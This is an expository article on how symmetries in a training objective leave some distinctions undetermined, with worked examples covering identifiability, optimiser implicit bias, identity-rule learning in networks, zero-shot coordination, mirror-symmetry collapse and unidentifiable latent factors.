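# Predicting which distinctions a model will fail to learn from symmetries in its objective

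## What an objective can and cannot tell apart

Training a model means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, to lower or raise a quantity called the objective. The objective is often a loss, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the correct answers, but it may also be a reward or a measure of how well the outputs follow a set of rules. A symmetry, or invariance, of an objective is a transformation that leaves the objective's value unchanged. Suppose that every cow in a set of training photographs stands on grass, and no other animal does. A classifier that responds to the cow's shape and one that responds to the grass then have the same loss, so replacing one with the other is a symmetry.

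Candidates that an objective scores equally form an equivalence class, and more data of the same kind will not separate them. Training still produces one member of the class, and whatever makes the learner prefer that member is its inductive bias. The architecture, the starting weights and the update rule all contribute to this bias. Researchers can often work out an objective's symmetries before training begins, so symmetries might be used to predict what a trained model will get wrong.

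### Identifiability

In *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction* (1949), Koopmans split inference into two steps, first from the observations to their probability distribution and then from that distribution to the equations that describe economic behaviour. A larger sample helps only with the first step.

Koopmans and Reiersol (1950), in *The Identification of Structural Characteristics*, put the problem in general form. They define a structure as a distribution of unobserved variables together with the equations that link them to the observed ones. Two structures are observationally equivalent if they generate the same distribution of observed variables. In present-day notation, write θ for the parameters of a model and p(θ) for the data distribution that they generate. Then:

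- θ is identifiable if p(θ) = p(θ′) implies θ = θ′.
- θ is identifiable up to T, where T is a set of transformations, if p(θ) = p(θ′) implies θ′ = t(θ) for some t in T.
- θ is partially identifiable if the data narrow it to an equivalence class with more than one member.

In Koopmans and Reiersol's economic example, a matrix A holds the coefficients of several linear equations and a vector u holds the random disturbances. Without further restrictions, another pair A*, u* is equivalent exactly when A* = TA and u* = Tu for some invertible matrix T. Any such mixture of the equations fits the data equally well. They point out that a forecaster doesn't need to tell equivalent structures apart as long as the economy's structure stays the same, because they all give the same forecast. The ambiguity becomes a difficulty when the structure changes, as they believe it does in the most relevant economic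 problems.

For neural networks, it is more natural to start from the loss. In *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) take all the weights that minimise the expected loss and compare the representations they produce, where a representation is the vector of internal activations a network computes for an input. The representation is identifiable up to a group of transformations, such as rotations, if any two minimisers give representations that differ only by a transformation in that group. Their definition also allows a small error ε. They call this property statistical identifiability and distinguish it from structural identifiability, which requires the representation to match the factors that generated the data. Repeated training runs can all produce the same representation, up to those transformations, without it matching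 those factors.

### A worked example with two features

Take a model with two input features, x1 and x2, whose output is w1·x1 + w2·x2. The correct output is x1. In every training example x2 happens to equal x1, so the model's output reduces to (w1 + w2)·x1. Half the average squared error is then

L(w1, w2) = ½ · m · (w1 + w2 − 1)²,

where m is the average of x1². The loss depends only on the sum of the weights. Adding any number c to w1 and subtracting it from w2 is therefore a symmetry, and the minima form the whole line w1 + w2 = 1. The sum is identifiable and the separate weights are not.

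Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the slope of the loss in that weight. Here both slopes equal m·(w1 + w2 − 1), so every step moves both weights by the same amount and w1 − w2 keeps its starting value. That value and the condition w1 + w2 = 1 determine the end point.

| Starting weights | Conserved w1 − w2 | Final weights | Output for (1, 0) | Output for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
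| (0, 0) | 0 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0.3, −0.1) | 0.4 | (0.7, 0.3) | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Correct answer | | | 1 | 0 |

Both trained models have zero loss on the training data and on any test set in which the two features agree. On the new input (1, 0), they give different wrong answers, 0.5 and 0.7.

The conserved difference is one case of a wider pattern reviewed in the survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025). If the loss is constant along some direction in weight space, the gradient has no component in that direction, so gradient descent does not move the weights along it. Curved symmetries behave similarly. If two weights enter the loss only as a product a·b, multiplying a by some number and dividing b by it leaves the loss unchanged, and a² − b² stays constant under gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps. The survey lists as an open question whether every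 conserved quantity comes from a known symmetry. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (Nguyen and Montúfar, 2026) has since given conditions under which the two correspond.

Different optimisers can reach different points on the line. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, show that if gradient descent reaches a minimum on a linear problem of this kind, it is the minimum nearest the starting point in Euclidean distance. Other update rules minimise other measures of distance. For instance, mirror descent with an entropy potential multiplies the weights instead of adding to them, and in the two-feature model it keeps the ratio w1/w2 constant. Starting from (0.6, 0.2), gradient descent ends at (0.7, 0.3) and mirror descent at (0.75, 0.25).

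Econometricians can report such a case as a set of possible values instead of a single answer. In *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, Manski (2003) first derives the full set of values compatible with the data alone, then examines how far each assumption shrinks it. Suppose 80 per cent of people answer a survey question and 60 per cent of those say yes. The share of the whole population who would say yes then lies between 48 per cent, if none of the nonrespondents would, and 68 per cent, if all of them would. Assuming that nonrespondents resemble respondents gives exactly 60 per cent, but the data cannot refute that assumption. Stronger assumptions narrow the set but make the inference less credible, a trade-off Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

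The same is true of the two-feature model. Zero training loss allows any number as the output for (1, 0), and only assumptions about the learner narrow the range. If neither weight can be negative, the output lies between 0 and 1. If the learner is gradient descent starting from (0, 0), the output is 0.5.

### Undetermined, erased and retained distinctions

A distinction is undetermined if the objective does not settle it, so that the starting weights, the learner's bias or chance do. In the example, the difference between x1 and x2 is undetermined, and two runs can differ on it. This also happens in practice. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) finds that, across many domains, models that perform equally well on ordinary test data differ on stress tests, and that important aspects of their decisions depend on choices as arbitrary as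 the random seed.

A distinction is erased if the trained model does not make it. The run that starts at (0, 0) erases the difference between the features, since its trained model outputs 0.5 for both (1, 0) and (0, 1).

Suppose the model now has a hidden layer with one unit that copies x1 and another that copies x2, and its output is their average. The outputs for (1, 0) and (0, 1) are still equal. But the first hidden unit minus the second is 1 in one case and −1 in the other, so a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from a representation, could separate them perfectly. This distinction is retained, meaning that it can still be read from the activations even though it doesn't affect the objective. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, found a related effect in a small autoencoder, a network that compresses its inputs and reconstructs them. A feature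 no longer appeared in the network's output, but restoring a single bias term while holding the representation fixed partly recovered its detection, because the signal had been below the output's activation threshold. They conclude that a feature's absence from the output is not enough evidence that the network has forgotten it.

"Undetermined" describes the objective, while "erased" and "retained" describe a particular trained model. A distinction can therefore be undetermined by the loss and missing from the output, yet still present in the activations. The loss has the same symmetry in every run above, so the symmetry alone is not enough to predict which outcome will occur. That also requires knowing the starting weights and the optimiser, and examining the network's internals.

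### Where a symmetry can act

Symmetries need not involve input features. The transformation can act on any part of the training problem.

| Acts on | Example of a transformation | What the objective leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Exchange two hidden units along with their connections | Which unit does which job |
| Inputs | Exchange two features that are always equal | Which feature drives the output |
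| Labels | Exchange the names of two clusters found without labels | Which cluster has which name |
| Latent variables | Reorder the unobserved factors assumed to have generated the data | Which learned factor is which |
| Rewards | Add one constant to the reward of every outcome under comparison | The zero point of the reward |

Weight symmetries limit what anyone can claim about a network's internals because, as the notebook *Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023) observes, the input-output mapping identifies at most an equivalence class of weights. In a purely linear network, one can apply any invertible matrix to the hidden layer and undo it in the next, so a feature represented by one unit has an equivalent version spread over many. The notebook suggests that something similar may hold for nonlinear networks. If so, finding a feature in a single unit is partly luck.

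A symmetry in the data does not necessarily give the weights a direction in which they can move without changing the loss. Let x1 and x2 vary independently with the same distribution, and let the target be x1 + x2. Swapping the features leaves the data distribution unchanged, but the loss has a single minimum, at weights (1, 1). In *Conservation Laws from Data Symmetry in Neural Networks*, Gallev, Shahverdi and Flinth (2026) examine when symmetric data produce new conserved quantities. They prove that, for finite symmetry groups and a class of losses that includes the logistic loss, no new ones arise from almost every starting point. With squared loss, new ones can arise in networks where the dependence on the inputs separates from the dependence on the weights. In the two-feature example where the features are always equal in training, the difference between the weights is conserved regardless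 of this result, because the gradient pushes both weights equally under any loss on the output.

### Architectural, task and contingent symmetries

Ersoy, Ladewig and Wiesner (2026), in *Informative Fisher Modes in Neural Networks as a Result of Explicit Symmetry Breaking*, sort symmetries by their origin. An architectural symmetry changes the weights but not the function the network computes, whatever the task. A task symmetry reflects a distinction that the complete task does not require. For example, a mirrored photograph of a cat is still labeled "cat". A contingent symmetry preserves the requirements imposed so far but may change the function in other ways, so a further requirement can remove it.

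Their smallest model has four weights and outputs a1·b1·x1 + a2·b2·x2. The full task sets a target for each product, a1·b1 and a2·b2 (1.2 and 0.8 in their illustrations). Rescaling the four weights independently gives a four-dimensional group of transformations. Fixing a1·b1 leaves three dimensions, and fixing a2·b2 as well leaves two. These two are architectural, because multiplying one weight in a pair and dividing the other by the same factor never changes the output. The freedom to change a2·b2 was contingent, and removing it adds one direction in which the loss curves upward at an exact fit. The Fisher information, which measures how far a small change in the weights alters the distribution of observations, also becomes positive in that direction.

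Ersoy and colleagues add a penalty of β/2 times the sum of squared weights, which lowers each learned product by β and sets it to zero once β reaches that product's target. At β = 1 the model keeps 0.2 of the feature with target 1.2 and drops the other feature, although minimizing the error alone would require learning both. The penalty also creates curvature along architectural directions, where the Fisher information stays zero, so curvature alone is poor evidence that a network has learned a feature. Ersoy and colleagues write down the contingent group for linear and deep linear networks, but leave open whether even an approximate version exists for nonlinear networks in general.

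Their partial tasks are a device for analysis, but one can also treat a training set as a partial statement of what its designers want. On that view, the shift between w1 and w2 in the two-feature example is contingent. Adding one training example, the input (1, 0) with target 1, removes it and leaves w1 = 1, w2 = 0 as the only minimum. Contingent symmetries are the ones to look for when forecasting errors, because architectural symmetries leave every output unchanged and task symmetries concern only what the task does not require. Architectural symmetries can still matter in fine-tuning. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that models with identical outputs but different weights may respond to it differently.

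### The prediction claim

The argument from a symmetry to a prediction has three premises. Let g be a transformation that swaps two cases, such as the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1).

1. The objective is symmetric: its value stays the same when g acts on the model and the data together.
2. The training data do not break the symmetry: applying g to them gives the same distribution of inputs and targets.
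3. Nothing else in training breaks it: the architecture, the distribution of starting weights, the update rule and any penalty treat the two cases alike.

Over many runs, the model's outputs therefore have the same distribution in both cases. If the correct answers differ, the model cannot be reliably right about both. Theorems on symmetric learners make this inference exact. In the two-feature model, if the two starting weights are drawn independently from the same distribution, w1 ends above w2 as often as below it, and the average output for (1, 0) is 0.5.

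Without premise 3, premises 1 and 2 establish only that the distinction is undetermined, and training can still settle it in a systematic way. Suppose the network doubles x2 before weighting it, so that its output is w1·x1 + 2·w2·x2. Gradient descent from (0, 0) now ends at (0.2, 0.4), which gives 0.2 for (1, 0) and 0.8 for (0, 1). The model relies heavily on the wrong feature, and nothing in the training data corrects it. In the original model, a small penalty on the squared weights removes the freedom to shift weight between the features but treats both alike, so every run ends near (0.5, 0.5) wherever it began.

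Premise 3 is also the hardest to check. One can read the symmetry of an objective off its formula and look for counterexamples in the data, but there is no obvious way to list everything else that might favour one case over another. An experiment by Reizinger and colleagues shows how large these other influences can be. They trained a Transformer, the usual architecture for language models, on strings of a's followed by the same number of b's. Such strings obey two rules: the counts match, and no a follows a b. Prompts that break the order rule never occur in training, so the loss is the same however the model completes them. The trained model still completed 43.7 per cent of these prompts with matching counts, averaged over 20 random seeds, compared with none before training. Two further models, given an extra training signal for or against the matching rule, reached the same minimal test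 loss but followed the rule at very different rates. One could predict from the loss alone that such models could differ, but not that ordinary training would favour the rule as often as it did.

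## When symmetry forces a learner to treat two inputs alike

For some neural networks, one can prove premise 3 from the architecture, the starting weights and the update rule. In *Invariance, encodings, and generalization*, Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper (2021) do this for the task of deciding whether the two letters of a word are the same, which people find easy. Suppose the training data label AA, GG, LL and MM as good and AG, LM, GL and MA as bad. Most people would then call YY good and YZ bad, although neither Y nor Z appears in the training data. Many standard networks trained on these data cannot distinguish the two words.

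### The theorem

Let D be a data set of inputs with labels, and let L(D, w) be the rating that a learner gives to the input w after training on D. Let τ be a transformation of the inputs, and let τ(D) be the data set that results from applying τ to every input and keeping its label. The theorem has two conditions:

1. The data are invariant: τ(D) = D.
2. The algorithm is invariant: L(τ(D), τ(w)) = L(D, w). Transforming both the training data and the new input leaves the rating unchanged.

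The learner then rates w and τ(w) alike. The proof is one line:

L(D, τ(w)) = L(τ(D), τ(w)) = L(D, w).

The first equality uses condition 1 and the second uses condition 2.

In the letter task, let τ swap Y and Z when they come second in a word, and leave every other word as it is. No training word contains either letter, so τ(D) = D. Since τ turns YY into YZ, any learner that meets condition 2 gives both words the same rating. The correct ratings are 1 for YY and 0 for YZ. If the learner gives both the rating r, between 0 and 1, its errors are 1 − r and r, which add up to 1.

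More data helps only if it distinguishes Y from Z. Tupper and Shahriari (2016) proved an earlier version of the theorem in *Which Learning Algorithms Can Generalize Identity-Based Rules to Novel Inputs?* They point out that a data set is also invariant if it contains both a word and its transform with the same label. Adding AY and AZ to the training data, both labelled bad, would therefore leave YY and YZ just as hard to separate. Adding AY alone would break the symmetry, but not necessarily in a way that teaches the rule.

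### How the encoding and the penalty decide

Whether condition 2 holds depends on how the network receives the letters. Let w now stand for the list of numbers that encodes a word. The first layer multiplies w by a weight matrix C, and the rest of the network receives only Cw. If a matrix T carries out τ, then C(Tw) = (CT)w. A network with first-layer weights C therefore has the same loss on the transformed data as a network with first-layer weights CT on the original data, so training can absorb the transformation into the first layer. It will do so unless the starting weights, the update rule or a penalty on the weights treats C and CT differently.

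| Training procedure | Transformations that the learner cannot detect |
|---|---|
| Reaching a unique minimum of the loss, no penalty | Any invertible linear map |
| Reaching a unique minimum with a penalty on squared weights | Orthogonal maps, meaning rotations and reflections |
| Reaching a unique minimum with a penalty on absolute weights | Signed permutations, which reorder coordinates and flip signs |
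| Stochastic gradient descent from random weights | Orthogonal maps |
| Adam, an optimiser that scales each weight's step separately | Signed permutations |

The two penalties differ because a rotation preserves the sum of squares but not the sum of absolute values. Rotating the weights (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives about (0.71, 0.71), which leaves the sum of squares at 1 but raises the sum of absolute values from 1 to about 1.41. The last two rows also require the starting weights to have the same distribution for C and CT. Independent draws from a normal distribution centred on zero meet this requirement for every orthogonal map.

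Brugiapaglia and colleagues concede that a unique minimum is a strong assumption. This assumption fails even in the letter task without a penalty, because the data do not constrain the weights attached to Y. Their results for stochastic gradient descent and Adam do not require it.

They compare three ways of encoding a letter as 26 numbers:

- A one-hot code has a 1 in the letter's own position and 0 elsewhere. Exchanging Y and Z swaps two coordinates, which is a permutation, so every row of the table applies.
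- A Haar code uses 26 randomly oriented unit vectors at right angles to each other. Exchanging Y and Z is then an orthogonal map but not usually a permutation, so the results for absolute-value penalties and for Adam no longer apply.
- A distributed code switches on three of the 26 positions for each letter, chosen at random. The exchange is generally not orthogonal, and the theorem makes no prediction for a network trained by gradient descent.

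Tupper and Shahriari credit the psychologist Gary Marcus with a simple explanation of the one-hot case. The input for Y is 0 throughout training, so the loss never moves the weights attached to it from their random starting values. In a distributed code, Y usually shares active positions with letters that do occur in training, so the weights attached to those positions have been trained.

A network trained on distributed codes still can't distinguish some inputs. If two unit vectors α and β are orthogonal to each other and to the codes of all 24 training letters, an orthogonal map can exchange them without changing the training data, so the network rates the "words" (α, α) and (α, β) alike. One could object that these are not valid inputs, since neither vector is likely to be the code of a real letter.

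### The letter and digit experiments

In their main experiment, Brugiapaglia and colleagues trained networks on the 24 words from AA to XX, labelled good, and 48 random mismatched words, labelled bad. They repeated this 40 times with new training sets. The feedforward networks had one to three hidden layers of 256 units and were trained with stochastic gradient descent. With one-hot and Haar codes, their ratings of new words showed no sign of the rule. With distributed codes, they rated YY and ZZ higher on average than YZ and ZY, though their ratings were far from perfect. The proof excludes activation functions with a kink, like the one these networks used, so the prediction held slightly outside its assumptions. In *Generalizing Outside the Training Set*, Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper (2020) had found the same pattern with the Adam optimizer.

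In Tupper and Shahriari's earlier experiment, networks with one-hot codes rated the training word AA near 1 but YY and ZZ only about 0.3, while other new words scored between 0.3 and 0.5. With distributed codes, YY and ZZ scored above 0.5, but so did YZ and ZY. This experiment used a different activation function and optimiser from the later one, and let each letter's code be any pattern of 26 bits instead of exactly three active ones. The results with distributed codes show that escaping the theorem's conditions does not guarantee that a network will learn the rule.

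The second experiment replaces letters with MNIST pictures of handwritten digits. One network classifies each picture and outputs ten probabilities, one per digit. A second network takes two of these lists and predicts whether the digits match. The second network was trained on 2,400 pairs of digits from 0 to 7, of which 800 matched, and then tested on pairs containing 8 or 9. The classifier was trained on all ten digits.

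A better classifier made the second network generalise worse to 8 and 9. The classifier's test error was lowest after 12 passes through its training data, but its output was then close to a one-hot code, and the second network generalised poorly. After a single pass, the output was noisier and the second network did better. The gap was clearest with three hidden layers, though a network with one gave the best results. This fits the theory, since the noise moves the codes away from being at right angles to each other. The evidence is weaker for the recurrent networks in the same experiment. With the undertrained classifier, they rated 88 and 99 higher, but they also rated the mismatched pairs higher.

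### Networks that share weights between the two inputs

A feedforward network has separate weights for the first and second letter, but a recurrent network reads the letters in turn and applies the same matrix C to both. Brugiapaglia and colleagues state a version of their result for recurrent networks, and *Generalization Limits of Graph Neural Networks in Identity Effects Learning* (2023) states one for networks that treat the two letters as linked nodes of a graph.

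Neither extension holds in the generality stated. Let u and v be the codes of the two letters, and let the network's output depend on the squared length of Cu − Cv. This is 0 for YY whatever C is, but positive for YZ for almost every random C. The two outputs therefore have different distributions, even if Y and Z never occur in training. The proof for recurrent networks shows that C and its transformed version CT have the same distribution, then substitutes CT for C in the second letter's position only. Equal distributions don't justify that step, because the two positions use the same random matrix. The same counterexample works for the graph networks if the output depends on the difference between the two nodes.

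Sharing weights thus makes it possible for a network to compare letters it has never seen, although training does not necessarily produce this ability. In the letter experiment, recurrent networks with one-hot and Haar codes still showed no sign of the rule, and with distributed codes they learned less of it than the feedforward networks did. *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021) makes a related point about copying binary numbers. Networks that never saw a 1 in the last position ordinarily fail to copy it, because nothing biases them toward using the same copying operation at every position, but a different architecture can supply that bias.

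Brugiapaglia and colleagues left open the question of transformers, which also apply the same weights at every position. *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (2023) sets up a general form of the test, in which a model trains on one alphabet and is then tested on symbols it has not seen. Examples include the same-or-different task and predicting the output of a print command whose argument is a new word.

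### Random starting weights and single runs

With random starting weights, the theorem guarantees only that YY and YZ have the same distribution of ratings across runs. Within one run, their ratings almost always differ. With a one-hot code, swapping the starting weights attached to Y and Z in second position turns a run that favours YY into one that favours YZ. Both runs are equally likely, so the learner ranks the two words correctly in about half of runs.

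This also limits accuracy. Suppose a word counts as good when its rating exceeds 0.5, and let p be the probability that this happens for YY, which is the same as for YZ. The network is right about YY with probability p and about YZ with probability 1 − p, so on average it gets one of the two right. Some runs will get both right by luck, and a tester who saw only one such run would wrongly conclude that the network had learned the rule.

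Arbitrary choices of this kind become a problem when separately trained models have to match each other. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two players who cannot communicate each choose one of ten levers. If they choose the same lever, they score 1 point for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Otherwise they score nothing. Relabelling the nine 1-point levers leaves the game unchanged.

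In self-play, the usual way to train for such games, one learner controls both players. It can settle on any of the nine levers and earn 1 point every time, but a separately trained partner may settle on a different one. If each chooses among the nine at random, they match one time in nine and earn about 0.11 on average. They would earn 0.9 every time if both chose the tenth lever. In experiments with 30 random seeds, Hu and colleagues found that self-play agents earned 1 point in training but failed to coordinate with agents from other runs.

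Their remedy, other-play, changes the objective. If J(π₁, π₂) is the expected reward when the players follow strategies π₁ and π₂, self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂), while other-play maximises the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all relabellings φ that leave the game unchanged. Choosing any of the nine levers then earns only 1/9 on average, because the relabelling moves the partner's choice at random among them. The tenth still earns 0.9, so both players learn to choose it. *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) reaches the same solution by restricting the strategies so that none can single out one of the nine.

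Hu and colleagues also tested the method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Permuting the card colours leaves the game's rules unchanged.

| Training method | Score with own partner | Score with separately trained partner |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
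| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

An agent's score with its own partner does not reveal the problem. The colour symmetry explains only part of the problem, though. The extra task of predicting whether a card is playable does not use the symmetry, yet it helped more than other-play did. The agents also differed in network architecture, not just random seed. In a small trial with 20 human players, the best other-play agent averaged 15.75 points and a self-play agent averaged 9.15.

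Language models receive the rules in words, and those words can lead them to favor one of two options with equal payoffs. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, gave models a game in which one player sees a cat or a dog and the other must guess which. A correct guess gains 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. The first player can signal with a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to reveal the animal, which guarantees a net gain of 5. Nothing in the payoffs links the light to either animal. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used it to mean a cat, while in one recorded game GPT-5.2 took it to mean a dog. Each model described its own reading as the natural one. Pairs of different models scored well below the guaranteed 5 points.

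The payoffs alone would not have predicted these choices. Renaming the signals "red" and "blue" changed how often models revealed the animal without changing the game. Telling GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy cut its rate of revealing the animal from about 75 per cent to about 5 per cent. It then switched on the light whichever animal it saw, so the signal carried no information. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reveal the animal more often. Newer models were not always better, as GPT-5.6 Sol revealed the animal far less often than GPT-5.2.

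### Collapse onto a mirror in weight space

In the letter task and the lever game, the training objective leaves a choice open. Symmetry can also make a network lose a distinction that its objective rewards, by trapping the weights in a state where the network has less capacity. Ziyin (2023), in *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning*, analyses losses with a mirror symmetry. In the simplest case there is a unit vector n in weight space such that

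ℓ(w) = ℓ(w − 2(n·w)n)

for all weights w and every training example. The formula reflects the weights in the plane at right angles to n. That plane, where n·w = 0, is the mirror. The general definition uses several such vectors at once.

In the two-feature model from the previous section, for example, exchanging w1 and w2 leaves the training loss unchanged. This exchange is a reflection across the line w1 = w2. On that line, the model gives both features the same weight, so it does not distinguish between them.

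If reflecting a model's parameters across a mirror leaves the loss unchanged, gradient descent that starts on the mirror stays on it, because the slope of the loss across the mirror is zero there. Suppose a hidden unit outputs a·tanh(b·x). Reversing the signs of both a and b leaves the output unchanged, so the mirror is the point a = b = 0. The slope in a is proportional to tanh(b·x) and the slope in b is proportional to a, so both are zero at that point. If training starts there and the network receives x only through this unit, it never learns to use x, however much doing so would lower the loss.

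Weight decay, the usual penalty on squared weights, pulls the weights towards mirrors through the origin because moving a point straight onto such a mirror shortens the weight vector. In the two-feature model, (0.7, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.5) fit the data equally well, but their sums of squares are 0.58 and 0.50. Ziyin proves that with strong enough weight decay, every minimum of the penalised loss lies on the mirror, even if the unpenalised loss is lower elsewhere. The penalty in Ersoy and colleagues' model had this effect and made the model drop its weaker feature.

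Noise in the gradient can also pull a model toward a mirror. Near the mirror, each training step multiplies the model's distance from it by a factor that depends on the batch of examples. Suppose the factor is 1.6 for half the batches and 0.5 for the rest. The average factor is 1.05, so gradient descent on the full data set increases the distance by 5 per cent a step. But one step of each kind multiplies the distance by 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8, so training on random batches typically shrinks it by about 11 per cent a step. Large learning rates and small batches make this shrinkage more likely.

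Different mirror symmetries reduce a model's capacity in different ways. According to Ziyin, symmetry under rescaling pairs of weights drives weights to zero, symmetry under rotation reduces the rank of weight matrices, and symmetry under exchanging hidden units makes the units identical. In *Parameter Symmetry Breaking and Restoration Determines the Hierarchical Learning in AI Systems*, Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out that the attention layers of transformers have all of these symmetries. They also propose that breaking and restoring such symmetries largely determines how networks learn. Their evidence includes a small network whose loss fell fastest when its hidden units stopped being identical. This result fits the hypothesis but is far from establishing it for large models.

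Ziyin adds or removes a symmetry and compares the results. Ordinary linear regression did not find a sparse solution at any learning rate. When each weight was written as a product of two parameters, which introduces a rescaling symmetry, solutions became sparser as the learning rate rose. In a matrix factorisation problem, noisier gradients lowered the rank of the solution, but the rank stayed full when extra connections removed the rotation symmetry. An image classifier trained with weight decay developed blocks of nearly identical units, which were rare without weight decay.

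### Removing the mirrors with syre

Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2024), in *Remove Symmetries to Control Model Expressivity and Improve Optimization*, propose a remedy called syre, short for "symmetry removal". It replaces the loss ℓ(θ) with

ℓ(θ + θ₀) + γ‖θ‖²,

where θ₀ is a small random vector, drawn once and then fixed, and γ is the strength of weight decay. Shifting the weights would merely move the mirrors if there were no weight decay. With it, the penalty remains centred on zero while the mirrors of the original loss have moved, so no reflection preserves both terms. Ziyin and colleagues prove that this removes every reflection symmetry with probability 1 if there are countably many of them. Continuous families, such as rotations, also require a slightly different penalty strength for each weight. The method does not require knowing the symmetries in advance.

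In one test, a network trained on MNIST started with some of its hidden units identical. Ordinary training with either stochastic gradient descent or Adam stayed trapped, but with syre, which removes symmetries, the starting point no longer affected the final loss. In another test, a network was trained without labels on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes. Ordinary training left 70 per cent of the directions in its final layer almost unused, and a simple classifier reading that layer was 22.2 per cent accurate. With syre, the unused share fell to zero and accuracy rose to about 32 per cent. Under ordinary training, a classifier reading the layer before it was 46.8 per cent accurate, so removing symmetries closed only about two fifths of the gap between the two layers.

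Ziyin and colleagues also trained a network on ten versions of MNIST in turn, each with the pixels in a different order. The ordinary network's accuracy fell as its representations lost rank, but with syre both accuracy and rank held up. In standard training on CIFAR-10, a small shift made no significant difference, which suggests that collapse was not limiting performance there. They leave large language models to future work and warn that a model with no symmetry may overfit.

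Syre restores capacity, but it doesn't ensure that the network learns the correct distinctions. In the two-feature model, syre might randomly move the centre of a weak penalty from (0, 0) to (−0.1, 0.1), which would shift the final weights from (0.5, 0.5) to about (0.4, 0.6). The model would then treat the two features differently, but give more weight to the wrong one. The opposite shift would have favoured the right one.

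## Which hidden factors can be recovered from data

The letter task had correct answers, so a tester could see where a network went wrong. Many networks learn instead from unlabelled data, and their designers hope the networks will recover the factors behind it, such as the size and colour of an object in a picture. Several sets of factors may fit the objective equally well.

A latent-variable model first draws a vector z of latent variables, the unobserved factors, from a distribution called the prior. A function g, the decoder, then turns z into an observation x, possibly with added noise. In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the decoder is a neural network, and a second network, the encoder, estimates z from x. Training raises a lower bound on the probability that the model assigns to the observed data, and this objective does not include the true factors.

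### The rotation argument

Suppose each picture shows a disc whose size z1 and brightness z2 are independent standard Gaussian variables, measured from their averages. Their joint density is

p(z1, z2) = (1/2π) · exp(−(z1² + z2²)/2),

which depends only on the distance from the origin. Let R be a rotation by 45 degrees:

u1 = (z1 − z2)/√2,  u2 = (z1 + z2)/√2.

Since u1² + u2² = z1² + z2², the rotated factors are also independent standard Gaussian variables. A second decoder, g′(u) = g(R⁻¹u), undoes the rotation and then applies g, so it produces the same picture from u = Rz as g produces from z.

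| Picture | Size and brightness (z1, z2) | Rotated factors (u1, u2) |
|---|---|---|
| Large disc, average brightness | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Average size, bright | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| Large and bright | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |

Both decoders give the same distribution of pictures, so even unlimited data cannot distinguish them. However, their factors mean different things. Raising u1 by 1 makes the disc 0.71 units larger and 0.71 units dimmer, and no rotated factor controls size alone.

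The same argument works for any angle and any number of factors. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) proves that the model remains unidentifiable with any other prior, as long as that prior is the same for every observation.

In factor analysis, where g is a matrix, statisticians call this problem factor rotation. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) explains it by counting equations and unknowns. Means and covariances completely describe Gaussian data. With n factors and n observed variables, there are n(n + 1)/2 distinct variances and covariances, but the matrix has n² unknown entries. For two factors, that makes three equations in four unknowns, which leaves the angle of rotation undetermined.

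Other distributions lack this symmetry. Two independent factors spread evenly between −1 and 1 fill a square, which a 45-degree rotation turns into a diamond. The rotated factors are uncorrelated but not independent, because when one is at its maximum the other must be 0. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this dependence to recover non-Gaussian factors from a linear mixture, up to their order, sign and scale. Mixtures of independent variables tend to be closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves, so ICA looks for the directions in which the data are least Gaussian.

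### Nonlinear mixtures

This remedy fails if g can be any smooth invertible function. *Nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1999) shows that there are then infinitely many solutions, generalising a construction that the statistician Darmois published in the early 1950s.

In data on people's heights and weights, we can replace each weight with its percentile among people of the same height. A tenth of tall people fall in the top tenth for their height, and so do a tenth of short people, so the percentile is independent of height. Height and percentile together still determine weight, so they are a valid pair of independent factors for these data.

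One could also start with weight and use the percentile of height among people of the same weight, or start with almost any smooth combination of the two. Each choice gives a different pair of factors, and knowing how the true factors are distributed does not show which pair is right, because one can stretch each new factor to have any distribution. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) describes the version for many variables, which replaces each variable in turn with its percentile given the ones before it.

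Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, apply the argument to disentanglement, the goal of having each learned factor follow one true factor. Let z consist of two or more independent factors with a joint density. Their theorem states that there are infinitely many invertible functions f such that:

- f(z) has the same distribution as z;
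- almost everywhere, a small change in any one component of z changes every component of f(z).

We can build such a function by converting each factor to a standard Gaussian variable, rotating the pair, and converting back. Suppose two factors are uniform between 0 and 1, and the first rises from 0.5 to 0.84 while the second stays at 0.5. The Gaussian versions move from (0, 0) to about (1, 0). A 45-degree rotation takes this new point to about (0.71, 0.71), and converting back gives about (0.76, 0.76), so both learned factors rise although only one true factor did. Linear ICA excludes this function because the conversions are nonlinear.

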